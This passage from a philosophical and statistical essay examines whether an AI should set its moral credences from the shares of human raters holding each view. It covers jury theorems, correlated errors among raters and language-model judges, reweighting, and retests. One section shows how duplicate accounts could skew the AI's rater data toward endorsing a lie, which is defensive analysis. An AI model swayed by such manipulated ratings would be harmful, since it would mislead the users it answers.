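P(rain | the forecaster's credence in rain is x) = x

and the proposal has the AI treat the population in the same way:

P(a view is right | its share of raters is x) = x

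Elga thinks such complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealized circumstances. He would follow his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but not if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. Similarly, an AI needs some moral judgment of its own to notice when the raters have reached an absurd verdict.

Current language models can supply some of that judgment. From the raters' reasons, a model can detect that one rater assumes the daughter will find out, and that another condemns all deception but makes exceptions for surprise parties. The model then has the raters' arguments as evidence as well as the count of their verdicts, and on Kelly's account of disagreement it should weigh both.

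Robinson's point still applies when argument can't settle a disagreement. Suppose two raters both reason correctly, but one starts from the premise that deception is a serious wrong in itself and the other from the premise that it matters only when it hurts someone. The model then has to judge the premises, which it learned to do from human writing and feedback. That doesn't make its judgment worthless, since people also learn morality from other people. But McGrath's difficulty applies to the model as much as to any philosopher, because nobody has an uncontested set of answers that could show that the model judges such premises better than the raters do.

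A model that favored its own assessment would repeat the mistake in the horse race. If it kept a credence of 0.7 in its own view whenever it disagreed with the raters, it would eventually conclude that it was a better moral judge than people, even though no one had checked any answers. It would be safer to use the model to find errors that the raters would acknowledge when shown them, but even that requires some agreement about what counts as an error. Robinson notes that people who disagree about whether a cinema is open usually agree about what would settle the question, whereas people who disagree about morality often don't. The result may therefore depend heavily on how the designer tells the model to gather and use moral evidence, and the designer may be less sure about that than about the moral question itself.

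### Why people give different verdicts

How much evidence a verdict provides about moral truth also depends on what caused it. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Vavova's example is two people who disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters crime. They may agree about what would justify a punishment. At best their verdicts are evidence about deterrence, and crime statistics are better evidence about that. An AI that treated such a disagreement as moral uncertainty would be hedging over moral questions on which the raters agree.

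Raters can also read the same case differently. One may take the daughter's question as a request for medical information, and another as a plea for reassurance. Their different verdicts are then about different acts, so the designer can learn more by clarifying the case than by averaging the answers.

Self-interest makes a verdict weaker evidence because the rater might have given the same verdict whichever moral view was right. A slave trader's approval of the slave trade is an example. Still, a designer shouldn't discard the verdicts of everyone with something at stake. Enslaved people had the greatest interest in abolition, but they also knew the most about what slavery was like.

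Disagreement can also come from errors of reasoning, sympathy and imagination. Vavova quotes the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau's suggestion that at least one such failing might explain why any given real-world ethical disagreement continues. She thinks these errors are especially likely when people's identity or politics is involved, and that agnosticism is then the right response. This supports being uncertain when people disagree, but not using the share of people who hold a view as the credence in it. If bias and confusion produced a 60–40 split, the split suggests that the question is easy to get wrong, but it doesn't follow that the more popular answer has a 60% chance of being right.

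Some verdicts are partly responses to other people's verdicts. In the survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants judged a dilemma, saw how Reddit users had split over it but none of their arguments, and then judged it again. They changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, against 5.3% in a control group that didn't see the split. Among those who weren't already at full confidence, 25.9% became more confident without changing their verdict, against 8.6% in the control group. A person may reasonably learn from what others think, but an AI that counts both the original verdicts and the verdicts they influenced is partly counting the same evidence twice.

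The disagreement that remains once all these causes are removed is about basic values, such as whether deception is wrong in itself. Vavova suspects that little of the disagreement among people who can count each other as peers is of this kind. Other researchers expect more of it to remain. Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014) discusses the claim by John Doris, Stephen Stich, Alexandra Plakias and their colleagues that cross-cultural studies have found moral disagreements that the usual explanations can't account for.

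The proposal needs this kind of disagreement, because the raters' verdicts bear directly on which moral view is right only when they disagree in this way. But Elga and Vavova find that people who disagree in this way also have the least common ground for judging who is reliable. A designer can discount a rater who has the facts wrong, but has no comparable way to find out whether people who value honesty for its own sake see something that others miss.

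### If there is no moral truth

So far I have assumed that there is something for the raters to be right about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes moral realism as the thesis that there are objective moral truths, independent of human practices and thinking. If realism is correct, a credence in the comfort view is a credence that the view is true.

Some philosophers cite disagreement itself as a reason to reject realism. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, examines several versions of this argument. He concludes that some clearly fail and that others pose a challenge, but that we have no reason to think realists can't meet it. Still, a designer can't simply assume that realism is true.

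If no moral view is true, then every moral view deserves a credence of zero, and the share of raters who hold a view shows only how popular that mistake is. Robinson accepts that if there are no facts about what morality requires, seeking a compromise may be the only sensible approach. A similar problem arises if moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs. Disapproving strongly of a lie isn't the same as being confident that it is wrong, so it isn't clear what a credence would measure.

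According to cultural relativism, there are moral facts, but they depend on a culture's practices. Members of one culture can still disagree about what its practices require, and their verdicts may be good evidence about that. But Robinson notes that two people from different cultures who seem to disagree may both be right about what is moral for them. Suppose 60 raters come from a culture where comforting lies are right, and 40 from one where they are wrong. An AI that turned their verdicts into credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would be mixing answers to two different questions. It would do better to settle the factual question of which culture the daughter belongs to.

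People disagree about whether there are moral facts, so one might hope to choose an approach on the basis of that disagreement. Robinson considers two opposed arguments for doing so. The first supports compromise:

1. Someone making a decision in the face of moral disagreement may not presuppose any contested moral claim.
2. Most actual moral disagreements are partly disagreements about whether moral facts exist.
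3. Treating verdicts as evidence of moral truth presupposes that moral facts exist, and seeking a compromise does not.
4. So most cases require a compromise.

Robinson objects that it is hard to accept the ban on contested moral claims without also banning all other contested claims. People also contest the methods for handling disagreement. If facts about the right method are moral facts, nobody can obey the ban. If they aren't, extending the ban to them would mean that no decision could be legitimate when people disagree about the method, which seems wrong.

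The second argument supports treating verdicts as evidence:

1. If there is any chance that moral facts exist, one ought to presuppose that they do.
2. So a decision should presuppose moral facts unless everyone involved is certain that there are none.
3. Treating verdicts as evidence presupposes moral facts, and seeking a compromise does not.
4. So most cases require treating verdicts as evidence.

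This argument relies on the idea that if there are no moral facts, it doesn't matter what one does, so one loses nothing by assuming they exist. Robinson replies that someone can doubt moral facts without doubting facts about rationality, in which case what one does still matters rationally. Even without moral facts, the daughter would care how the assistant answered her, and the raters would care how it made decisions on their behalf.

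Robinson concludes that metaethical disagreement can't settle the choice. An AI trying to act morally may as well presuppose moral facts, but one of those facts might be that it ought to seek a fair compromise when people disagree. This seems right to me as a reply to both arguments, but it doesn't show what the AI's credences are about, which the proposal still needs to specify.

### What could settle the doubt?

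Some AI researchers describe a morally uncertain agent as having an uncertain utility function, meaning the value it gives to outcomes depends on facts it doesn't yet know. On this account, moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

Imagine an AI that will value comfort if a certain coin landed heads and honesty if it landed tails. If the coin is in a drawer, the AI has a reason to look. But if someone flipped the coin inside a sealed box and then destroyed the box, so that the AI can never learn the result, it will give each value a weight of one half forever. It will then behave the same way as an AI that has no doubt about its values and gives comfort and honesty equal weight.

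The lie to the daughter shows what is at stake in the test. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, a doubtful agent tells the truth, which scores 0. If the agent could first learn which view was right, there is a 0.6 chance that it would discover that the comfort view was right and tell the lie, gaining 1 unit. Otherwise it would tell the truth as before. The information is therefore worth up to

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 units

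and the agent should be willing to give up something to get it, for instance by consulting someone or listening to an argument.

By contrast, Martinho and colleagues redefine credence as the share of raters who hold a view. An AI using this definition could estimate the shares more accurately by surveying more people. But if it surveyed everyone and found that exactly 60% held the comfort view, it would have nothing left to learn and its credence would still be 0.6. For practical purposes, it would be certain of a blended morality on which the lie is worse than the truth by 1.4 units.

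A designer can avoid this by treating the shares as a starting point that other evidence could change, such as a new argument or the discovery that most supporters of a view had misunderstood the case. The designer might also say that the credences are about which view people would accept if they were better informed and had thought longer. That would give the AI something to investigate even if moral realism is false, although people might still disagree under those conditions.

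The test concerns what uncertainty does for an agent, so doubt can be sincere and still fail it. One can object that this is too strict, because a person can sincerely wonder how the destroyed coin landed, and moral doubt may be equally real even if nothing could ever settle it. But doubt that no observation or argument could change can't lead the AI to look for a better answer, and looking for one is a large part of why anyone would want an AI to be uncertain.

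### Popular morality and popular physics

Even if there is a moral truth, a survey may be a bad way to find it. Robinson warns that if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, relying on people's votes would produce an inaccurate "folk morality", just as it would produce an inaccurate "folk physics".

Educated crowds can be wrong too, as Cosker-Rowland's account of the Monty Hall problem shows. In 1990, a reader asked the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant about a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch to the remaining door, and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to tell her she was wrong. She was right, because switching wins two times out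 of three. The controversy died down only after she and the magazine collected the results of about 1,000 school experiments. An AI that had set its credence by counting those letters would have made a serious mistake, and ethics has no comparable experiment that would correct a mistake like that.

The best reply to the comparison is that moral verdicts are more like observations than theories. People are good at reporting that a ball fell even though they are bad at explaining why, and physicists need such reports to test their theories. Philosophers similarly use verdicts about cases to test moral theories. Robinson remarks that all moral theories seem to give very wrong verdicts in at least some cases, and we notice this by using ordinary moral judgment. If this is right, a designer should trust raters' verdicts on particular cases more than their answers about whether consequentialism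 is true.

This reply doesn't show that the verdicts are reliable, because nothing can confirm a verdict the way a camera can confirm that the ball fell. But it does show why a designer can't just ignore them. We can reject folk physics because we can check physicists' predictions. If McGrath is right that we can't identify moral experts in this way, a designer who ignores the public has to rely on some smaller group's moral judgment, probably their own, which nobody has checked either.

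Slavery is the hardest historical example for anyone who trusts popular morality. Sherman discusses David Killoren's suggestion that most of our epistemic peers and superiors throughout history have probably found slavery permissible. Sherman isn't convinced, partly because the surviving views are mostly those of the powerful, who were most likely to benefit from it. Still, a survey of free citizens in a slave-owning society could easily have found a large majority in favor.

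The proposal does have an advantage over a majority vote here. Suppose 90 of 100 raters consider keeping slavery better than abolishing it by 1 unit, and ten abolitionists consider it worse by 50. Under MEC,

EC(slavery) = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1

so the AI would favor abolition even though its credences came from a population that was mostly wrong. It could do this only because the survey included some abolitionists and recorded how serious they thought the wrong was. If the designer had asked 100 slave owners, none of whom objected, the same calculation would have given slavery a score of 1.

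## How far should a split among raters move an AI's credence, and what if the raters are not independent?

If people do better than chance on hard moral questions, which nobody has shown, each verdict is some evidence about which view is right. The AI still has to work out how much evidence 100 verdicts provide. Under the proposal, a 60–40 split gives a credence of 0.6, but probability theory gives that number only in special cases.

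### From a split to a credence

Suppose exactly one of the two views about the lie to the daughter is right, and the AI starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Each rater picks the right view with probability p, whichever view that is, and the raters make their mistakes independently.

If the comfort view is right, the 60 raters who chose it are correct and the other 40 are mistaken, which has probability p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰. If the honesty view is right, the 60 are the mistaken ones, which has probability (1 − p)⁶⁰ × p⁴⁰. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities. The starting odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds on the comfort view are

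p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰ / (1 − p)⁶⁰p⁴⁰ = (p/(1 − p))²⁰

The exponent is the margin of votes, 60 − 40. The same cancellation works for any split, so the odds are p/(1 − p) raised to the margin. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the credence.

If each rater is right 55% of the time, p/(1 − p) is about 1.22. Raised to the 20th power, it is about 55, so the credence is 55/56, or about 0.98. That is well above 5/6, the credence at which MEC switches from the truth to the lie. The lie now scores about 0.9, so the AI should tell it, whereas under the proposal the same 100 verdicts lead it to tell the truth. Any p above about 0.52 reverses the choice.

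If p is 0.5, the raters do no better than chance, and the credence stays at 0.5. If p is 0.45, the credence in the comfort view falls to 0.02, because a majority of people who are wrong more often than right is evidence against the view they favor. The credence is 0.6 only if p is about 0.505, barely better than chance.

Even that match disappears when the number of raters changes. The table gives the credence in the comfort view when 60% of raters choose it.

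| Chance that each rater is right | 10 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.505 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

On these assumptions, only the margin in votes matters, so 60–40, 20–0 and 510–490 splits are equally strong evidence. The proposal instead gives credences of 0.6, 1 and 0.51. The share of raters who favor comfort is a good estimate of how likely the next rater is to favor it, which is different from how likely the comfort view is to be right.

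The starting credence matters too. An AI that found the arguments against deception persuasive might start with a credence of only 0.1 in the comfort view. With p at 0.55, the verdicts would multiply its odds of 1 to 9 by 55 and raise its credence to about 0.86, which is barely enough for it to still tell the lie.

The calculation also assumes that raters are equally good at recognizing either view when it is right, but people may lean towards one. Suppose that 75% of people would choose the comfort view if it were right, and that 65% would choose it even if the honesty view were right, because they dislike causing pain. A result of 60% is then closer to what the AI should expect if the honesty view is right. The odds on the comfort view are (0.75/0.65)⁶⁰ × (0.25/0.35)⁴⁰, or about 0.008, so the AI should be almost certain of the honesty view even though most raters rejected it.

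The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives an example of the same lopsidedness on a factual question. A panel of climate experts may be very good at rejecting the claim that temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees when it is false, but bad at accepting it when it is true. Interpreting their vote requires knowing how they would have voted if the claim were true and if it were false, and a survey of moral verdicts records only the votes people actually cast.

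### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a crowd of fallible judges is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and this likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right 57% of the time in a group of three, about 84% of the time in a group of 101, and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 1,001.

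These figures are for someone who hasn't seen the votes yet. An AI that has counted them should also use the margin. If 101 raters split 51–50, its credence in the majority's view should be only 0.55, even though majorities in groups of that size are right 84% of the time.

When p is below one half, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time with 101 voters and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001. A designer who isn't sure that the raters beat chance therefore can't guard against error by surveying more of them, because if they do worse than chance, a bigger survey would make the AI more confident in the wrong answer.

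The voters don't all have to be equally reliable. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right if the voters' average probability of being right is above one half, and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Small groups can be exceptions. In one of their examples, three voters are each right 80% of the time and two are always wrong. The average is 0.48, but the majority is right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), when all three good voters are right. Unequal reliability also undermines Condorcet's claim that adding voters always helps, because the new voters may be worse than the old ones.

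Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is a fact about which option is correct, but it does not require moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard constructed by a society would be enough, provided it existed before the vote. If the designer instead defined the right answer as whatever most raters chose, the majority would be right by definition, and the AI would learn nothing from the fact that it was right.

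### Raters who share influences

Independence requires more than keeping raters from copying one another. Voters in a secret ballot can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The encyclopedia lists several common causes of votes, including shared evidence, language and concepts, and even noise or heat in the room. Two raters who have never met may have grown up with the same stories about kind lies, and if those stories misled one of them, they probably misled the other.

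How far a split among raters should move an AI's credence depends on whether the raters' errors are correlated. Two excellent judges will often agree simply because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated.

Suppose that the errors of any two raters have correlation r. Score each rater 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and let v be the variance of one rater's score. If n raters are independent, the variance of their average score is v/n. If they are correlated, every pair of raters adds to it, and the variance is

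(nv + n(n − 1)rv)/n² = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average over fewer, independent raters would have the same variance if their number were

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of raters is a measure that goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For 100 raters with a correlation of 0.1, it is 100/10.9, or about 9.

A rough way to correct the AI's credence is to shrink the margin in the same proportion, from 20 to about 1.8. With p at 0.55, the odds on the comfort view become 1.22 raised to the power 1.8, or about 1.44. A correlation too weak to notice between any two raters is enough to lower the credence from 0.98 to about 0.59, so the AI should tell the truth again.

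Asking more people barely helps, because the effective number of independent raters approaches 1/r as n grows, which here is 10. If a million raters split 60–40 with the same correlation, the credence would be 0.60.

That number depends on the particular values of p and r. For splits close to even, the share and the credence roughly match when the effective number multiplied by the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) is about 2, as it is here (10 × 0.2). If r were 0.02, a very large crowd with the same 60–40 split would justify a credence of about 0.88. Even with r at 0.1, the share and the credence don't match for lopsided votes. A unanimous crowd of any size would justify a credence of at most about 0.88, whereas the proposal would make the AI certain.

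Shrinking the margin is only an approximation, because an average correlation leaves out who depends on whom. In an extreme case, the 60 comfort raters belong to one community, where everyone repeats a single opinion, and the 40 honesty raters to another, where everyone repeats a different one. If the two opinions arose independently, the AI has one piece of evidence on each side, so the margin is 1 − 1 = 0 and the credence is exactly 0.5, whatever p is. The average correlation over all pairs of raters is about 0.52, so the approximate method gives 1.9 effective raters and, with p at 0.55, a credence of 0.52, which is close enough to the exact answer.

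Suppose that the 60 still repeat one opinion but the 40 reached theirs independently. The true margin is then 39 in favor of honesty, and the credence in the comfort view should be about 0.0004. The approximate method still gives the comfort view a credence of 0.53, because it shrinks both sides equally even though only the 60 are copies.

### When the shared evidence is misleading

Krishna Ladha showed in the early 1990s that the conclusion of Condorcet's theorem can hold for correlated votes if the average correlation is low enough. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, in one natural model of equally competent voters, positive correlation makes a correct majority less likely, and adding voters can then lower that chance further until the group reaches a certain size. He also found a family of cases in which correlation makes no difference, another sign that r alone doesn't determine how reliable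 a group is.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved more generally that a suitable voting rule will find the right answer in a very large population if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. (Covariance is correlation before adjusting for how much each voter's answers vary.) Whether real raters meet this condition depends on where the correlation comes from. If people copy each other only within circles of ten, 1,000 raters contain 100 independent opinions and 10,000 raters contain 1,000. But if everyone absorbed the same moral outlook at school, the correlation doesn't fall as the sample grows.

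In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to the scene of a crime. All the jurors see the hair, and each is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, but even the ideal observer would be misled. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer's interpretation, so the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

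The moral counterpart of the evidence in court is whatever the raters all learned from, such as their society's stories, arguments and experience of lies. Suppose there is an 80% chance that this shared material points to the right view, and each rater interprets it correctly with probability 0.55. After a 60–40 split, the credence in the comfort view is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.79

which is below 5/6, so the AI should tell the truth. With more raters and the same split, the credence would rise towards 0.8 and stop there. No survey of this society, however large, could justify the lie. Dietrich and List (2004) draw a similar conclusion about courts in the published version of their paper: depending on how much certainty a conviction requires, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt.

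The same arithmetic applies to an AI that isn't sure how good its raters are. If it has a credence of 0.8 that each rater is right 55% of the time and 0.2 that each is right 45% of the time, its credence in the majority verdict also ends up at 0.79. However many raters it asks, its confidence in the majority can't exceed its confidence that people do better than chance on this kind of question.

This makes Condorcet's two conditions hard to satisfy together. Raters are more plausibly independent once we hold fixed everything that influenced them all. But if one of those influences was misleading, people exposed to it are more often wrong than right. Free citizens of a slave-owning society might each have thought about slavery on their own and still have started from the same self-serving assumptions. Their errors would be independent given those assumptions, and surveying more of them would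 only make a wrong majority more likely.

### How correlated are real raters?

To measure the correlation between errors, a researcher has to know which answers are errors. Contested moral cases have no answer key, so the best estimates come from other tasks.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used language-inference questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. Ten human labels carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. By the formula, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. However, Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each question's overall results, as if the annotators were interchangeable. The estimate therefore reflects questions that mislead people in general but misses any tendency of particular people,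 such as those with the same schooling, to err together. For human forecasters, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier work. At 0.3, 100 raters count as about 3 independent ones.

Studies of value-laden judgments usually report how much raters agree, which is less informative than how independent they are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Raters can disagree this much without being independent. Here the disagreement followed the experts' different clinical frameworks, so more experts from the same school would probably have given similar ratings.

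*That is Unacceptable* (2025), on the moral foundations of "canceling", found something similar among ordinary annotators. Their agreement about what was acceptable was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping the 57 annotators by their scores on five moral foundations produced two clusters, of 41 and 16 people. This makes the case of two communities look less artificial and is a reason to examine a sample's structure before trusting any average, though it doesn't prove that the members of a cluster got their views from the same source.

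Dependence is easier to recognize when raters can see other people's verdicts. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the more Reddit users disagreed with a participant, the more likely the participant was to switch sides or lose confidence, and the less likely to gain confidence. This pushes people in the minority towards the majority and widens the margin without adding evidence. When participants could also see how certain each side was, those in the minority held firm more often if their own side was at least as certain as the majority.

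The obvious way to keep raters independent is to collect each verdict before the rater sees anyone else's. This assumes that the rater hasn't already encountered the majority opinion elsewhere, which is plausible for an unusual dilemma but not for abortion. It also loses any benefit from discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually improves people's judgment, even though it gives them more influences in common. A designer could record verdicts both before and after a discussion, as long as the AI doesn't count a rater's two verdicts as separate evidence.

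### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly use panels of language models as judges because they are cheaper than people, but the models' errors are much more correlated than people's. In Kohli's main test, nine models from seven families answered 1,000 language-inference questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

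Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On general comparisons, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. On safety-related comparisons, which are closer to moral judgment, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

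Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent opinions, and neither does choosing the best ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by adding five weaker models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on the general comparisons. But a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right slightly more often than a majority vote of the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%), so a designer has to consider accuracy as well as independence.

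Varying the instructions or repeating the question adds even less. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, calculated that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

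None of these tasks required a moral verdict. But models that share training data and training methods probably also share moral blind spots, so a split among them could be much weaker evidence than the same split among independent raters. If 100 model verdicts on the lie split 60–40 with Kohli's correlation of 0.39, their effective number is 2.5, and with p at 0.55 the AI's credence should be about 0.53. Models are also a poor way to estimate how human verdicts are distributed. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models recovered the distribution of human labels on language-inference questions about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

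### Duplicate accounts

Fake accounts run by one person are perfectly correlated raters. Suppose 80 real people split 40–40 over the lie, and someone who wants the AI to lie adds fake accounts that favor the comfort view. If the AI follows the proposal, it takes 161 fake accounts to push that view's share above 5/6. If the AI uses the Bayesian formula with p at 0.55 and mistakes every account for an independent person, nine are enough to push its credence above 5/6. The proposal is a poor account of evidence, but it is much harder to manipulate in this way than the better Bayesian formula is when the AI wrongly assumes independence.

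A designer can delete accounts that share a device, a payment method or suspiciously similar wording, but this works only if these are reliable signs of duplication. Identical verdicts aren't enough evidence, because honest people with the same moral view will also agree on many cases. Checking identity documents works better against one person with many accounts, but it skews the sample if the people it puts off have different moral views from those who remain. Someone who condemns a practice that their neighbors or government approve of, for example, may have good reason to stay anonymous.

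Identity checks also can't catch 30 real people who each paste the case into the same chatbot and submit its answer, though together they provide little more information than one verdict. Supervised interviews would prevent this, but they might cost so much that the designer could afford far fewer raters. That could still be a good trade, since 100 raters with a correlation of 0.1 provide only as much information as nine independent ones.

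### Recruitment and reweighting

Even genuine and independent raters may be an unrepresentative sample. The annotators of *MFTCXplain* (2025), a collection of hate speech labeled for its moral content, were on the whole more liberal, better educated and from richer households than average for their countries. Such differences can change the share of raters who give each verdict. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), the principles that annotators favored varied with their first language. All groups valued virtue highly, but Spanish speakers put more emphasis on collective well-being, Russian speakers on duty, and Arabic and Hindi speakers on rights. A designer would therefore probably find more utilitarians among Spanish-speaking raters than among Russian-speaking ones.

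Survey researchers correct for this by reweighting. Suppose that half the population went to university but 80 of the 100 raters did. Among those 80, 56 favor comfort, and among the other 20 only four do, which gives the familiar total of 60. To match the population, each graduate should count as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a rater and each non-graduate as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The comfort view's share becomes

(56 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5)/100 = 0.45

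and the majority changes sides.

This correction assumes that the designer knows the population's make-up, has picked the characteristics that matter, and can treat the 20 non-graduates who took part as typical of those who didn't. The last assumption is the riskiest, since people who volunteer to judge moral dilemmas may differ from their neighbors in ways that a census doesn't record. Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier, because it relies heavily on a few people. These 100 raters give an estimate only as precise as one from 64 equally weighted raters, according to another of Kish's formulas, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

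An AI could learn what a population thinks from a perfectly representative sample, but the population could still be wrong, and its verdicts could still reflect influences that everyone in it shares.

A designer could instead give less weight to raters who tend to be wrong together. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine forecasts from 15 models and found that it gave more weight to models with independent errors than to models that were individually accurate. But the program learned its weights from questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples. Even with the correct answers available, the stable weighting methods Kohli tested recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the models were not independent.

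For moral verdicts, the only trusted examples are easy cases, and raters may be more independent on those than on hard ones. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.7 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, but only 2.2 on the full set. A designer who calibrated the weights on easy cases could overestimate how much evidence the raters' agreement provides on hard ones.

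Weighting for independence also conflicts with counting everyone equally, which was one reason for using shares. With the two communities, an AI that treats the verdicts as evidence should give each community's shared opinion the same weight, so each of the 60 comfort raters counts for less than each of the 40 honesty raters. People in the larger community could fairly object that a view they learned from one another is still their own.

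## Can recorded verdicts distinguish a doubtful population from a divided one?

The calculations so far used only the number of raters on each side. A 60 to 40 count in favor of lying to the grieving daughter can come from two different populations. In the doubtful population, each of the 100 raters has a credence of 0.6 in the comfort view. Each says "lie" 60% of the time and "tell the truth" 40% of the time, because different considerations strike them on different days. In the divided population, 60 raters are certain that the assistant should lie, and 40 are certain that it should tell the truth.

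Under the proposal, the AI has a credence of 0.6 for both populations. Every rater in the doubtful population shares that credence, but nobody in the divided population does. If the AI defended its caution there by claiming that people are unsure about comforting lies, it would be wrong about all 100 raters. The difference also affects what the AI should do next, because torn raters might welcome an argument or another detail of the case, while raters who are already certain may have heard the arguments and rejected them.

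### One answer each

Let pᵢ be the probability that rater i says "lie" when asked, and score that answer 1 and the other answer 0. The variance of one rater's answers is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is zero for someone who always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, 0.25, for someone who is evenly torn. If p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, the variance of everyone's answers together is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

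The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variation within raters, and the variance of the pᵢ is the variation between them.

In the doubtful population every pᵢ is 0.6, so the variation within raters is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the variation between them is zero. In the divided population, 60 raters have a pᵢ of 1 and 40 have a pᵢ of 0. The variation within raters is zero, and the variation between them is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

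A survey that asks each rater once can measure only the total variance, which is 0.24 in both populations. In each, a randomly chosen rater says "lie" with probability 0.6. A sample of 1,000 people from a large population of either kind therefore has the same possible results with the same probabilities, so no statistical method can tell the populations apart, and a larger sample doesn't help.

Asking the same people again can distinguish a doubtful population from a divided one. If rater i gives one of two verdicts with probability pᵢ, they give the same answer twice with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². In the doubtful population, where each rater gives one verdict with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, about 52% of raters should repeat their answer. In the divided population, all of them should. The expected share who repeat their answer is 1 minus twice the average variance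 within raters, so a designer can calculate that variance from a retest and subtract it from the total to get the variance between raters.

This assumes that raters consider the question afresh each time. If they remember their earlier answer and stick to it, a doubtful population will look divided.

### Doubt that looks like agreement

Suppose that all 100 raters again have a credence of 0.6 in the comfort view, but each reports whichever answer they think is more likely to be right. All 100 say "lie", and say it again a week later, so the verdicts vary neither between raters nor over time. An AI that follows the proposal becomes certain of the comfort view, scores the lie at 1, and tells it, even though the lie scores −1.4 on the raters' own credences.

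These raters believe exactly what the doubtful raters believe and differ only in how they turn a credence into an answer, yet that difference raises the AI's credence from 0.6 to 1 and reverses its decision. Reporting the likelier answer is also a normal way to respond, since most surveys ask for it.

A retest can't detect this kind of doubt. Suppose that 60 raters have a credence of 0.51 in the comfort view and 40 have a credence of 0.51 in the honesty view. If they all report the answer they find likelier, they split 60–40 and repeat themselves perfectly, just as the 100 certain raters do. Inconsistent answers are ambiguous too, because someone who is sure that two options are equally good may pick one on the first test and the other on the retest. So a retest measures how steady people's answers are, which is related to how sure they are but isn't the same thing.

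### How steady are moral verdicts?

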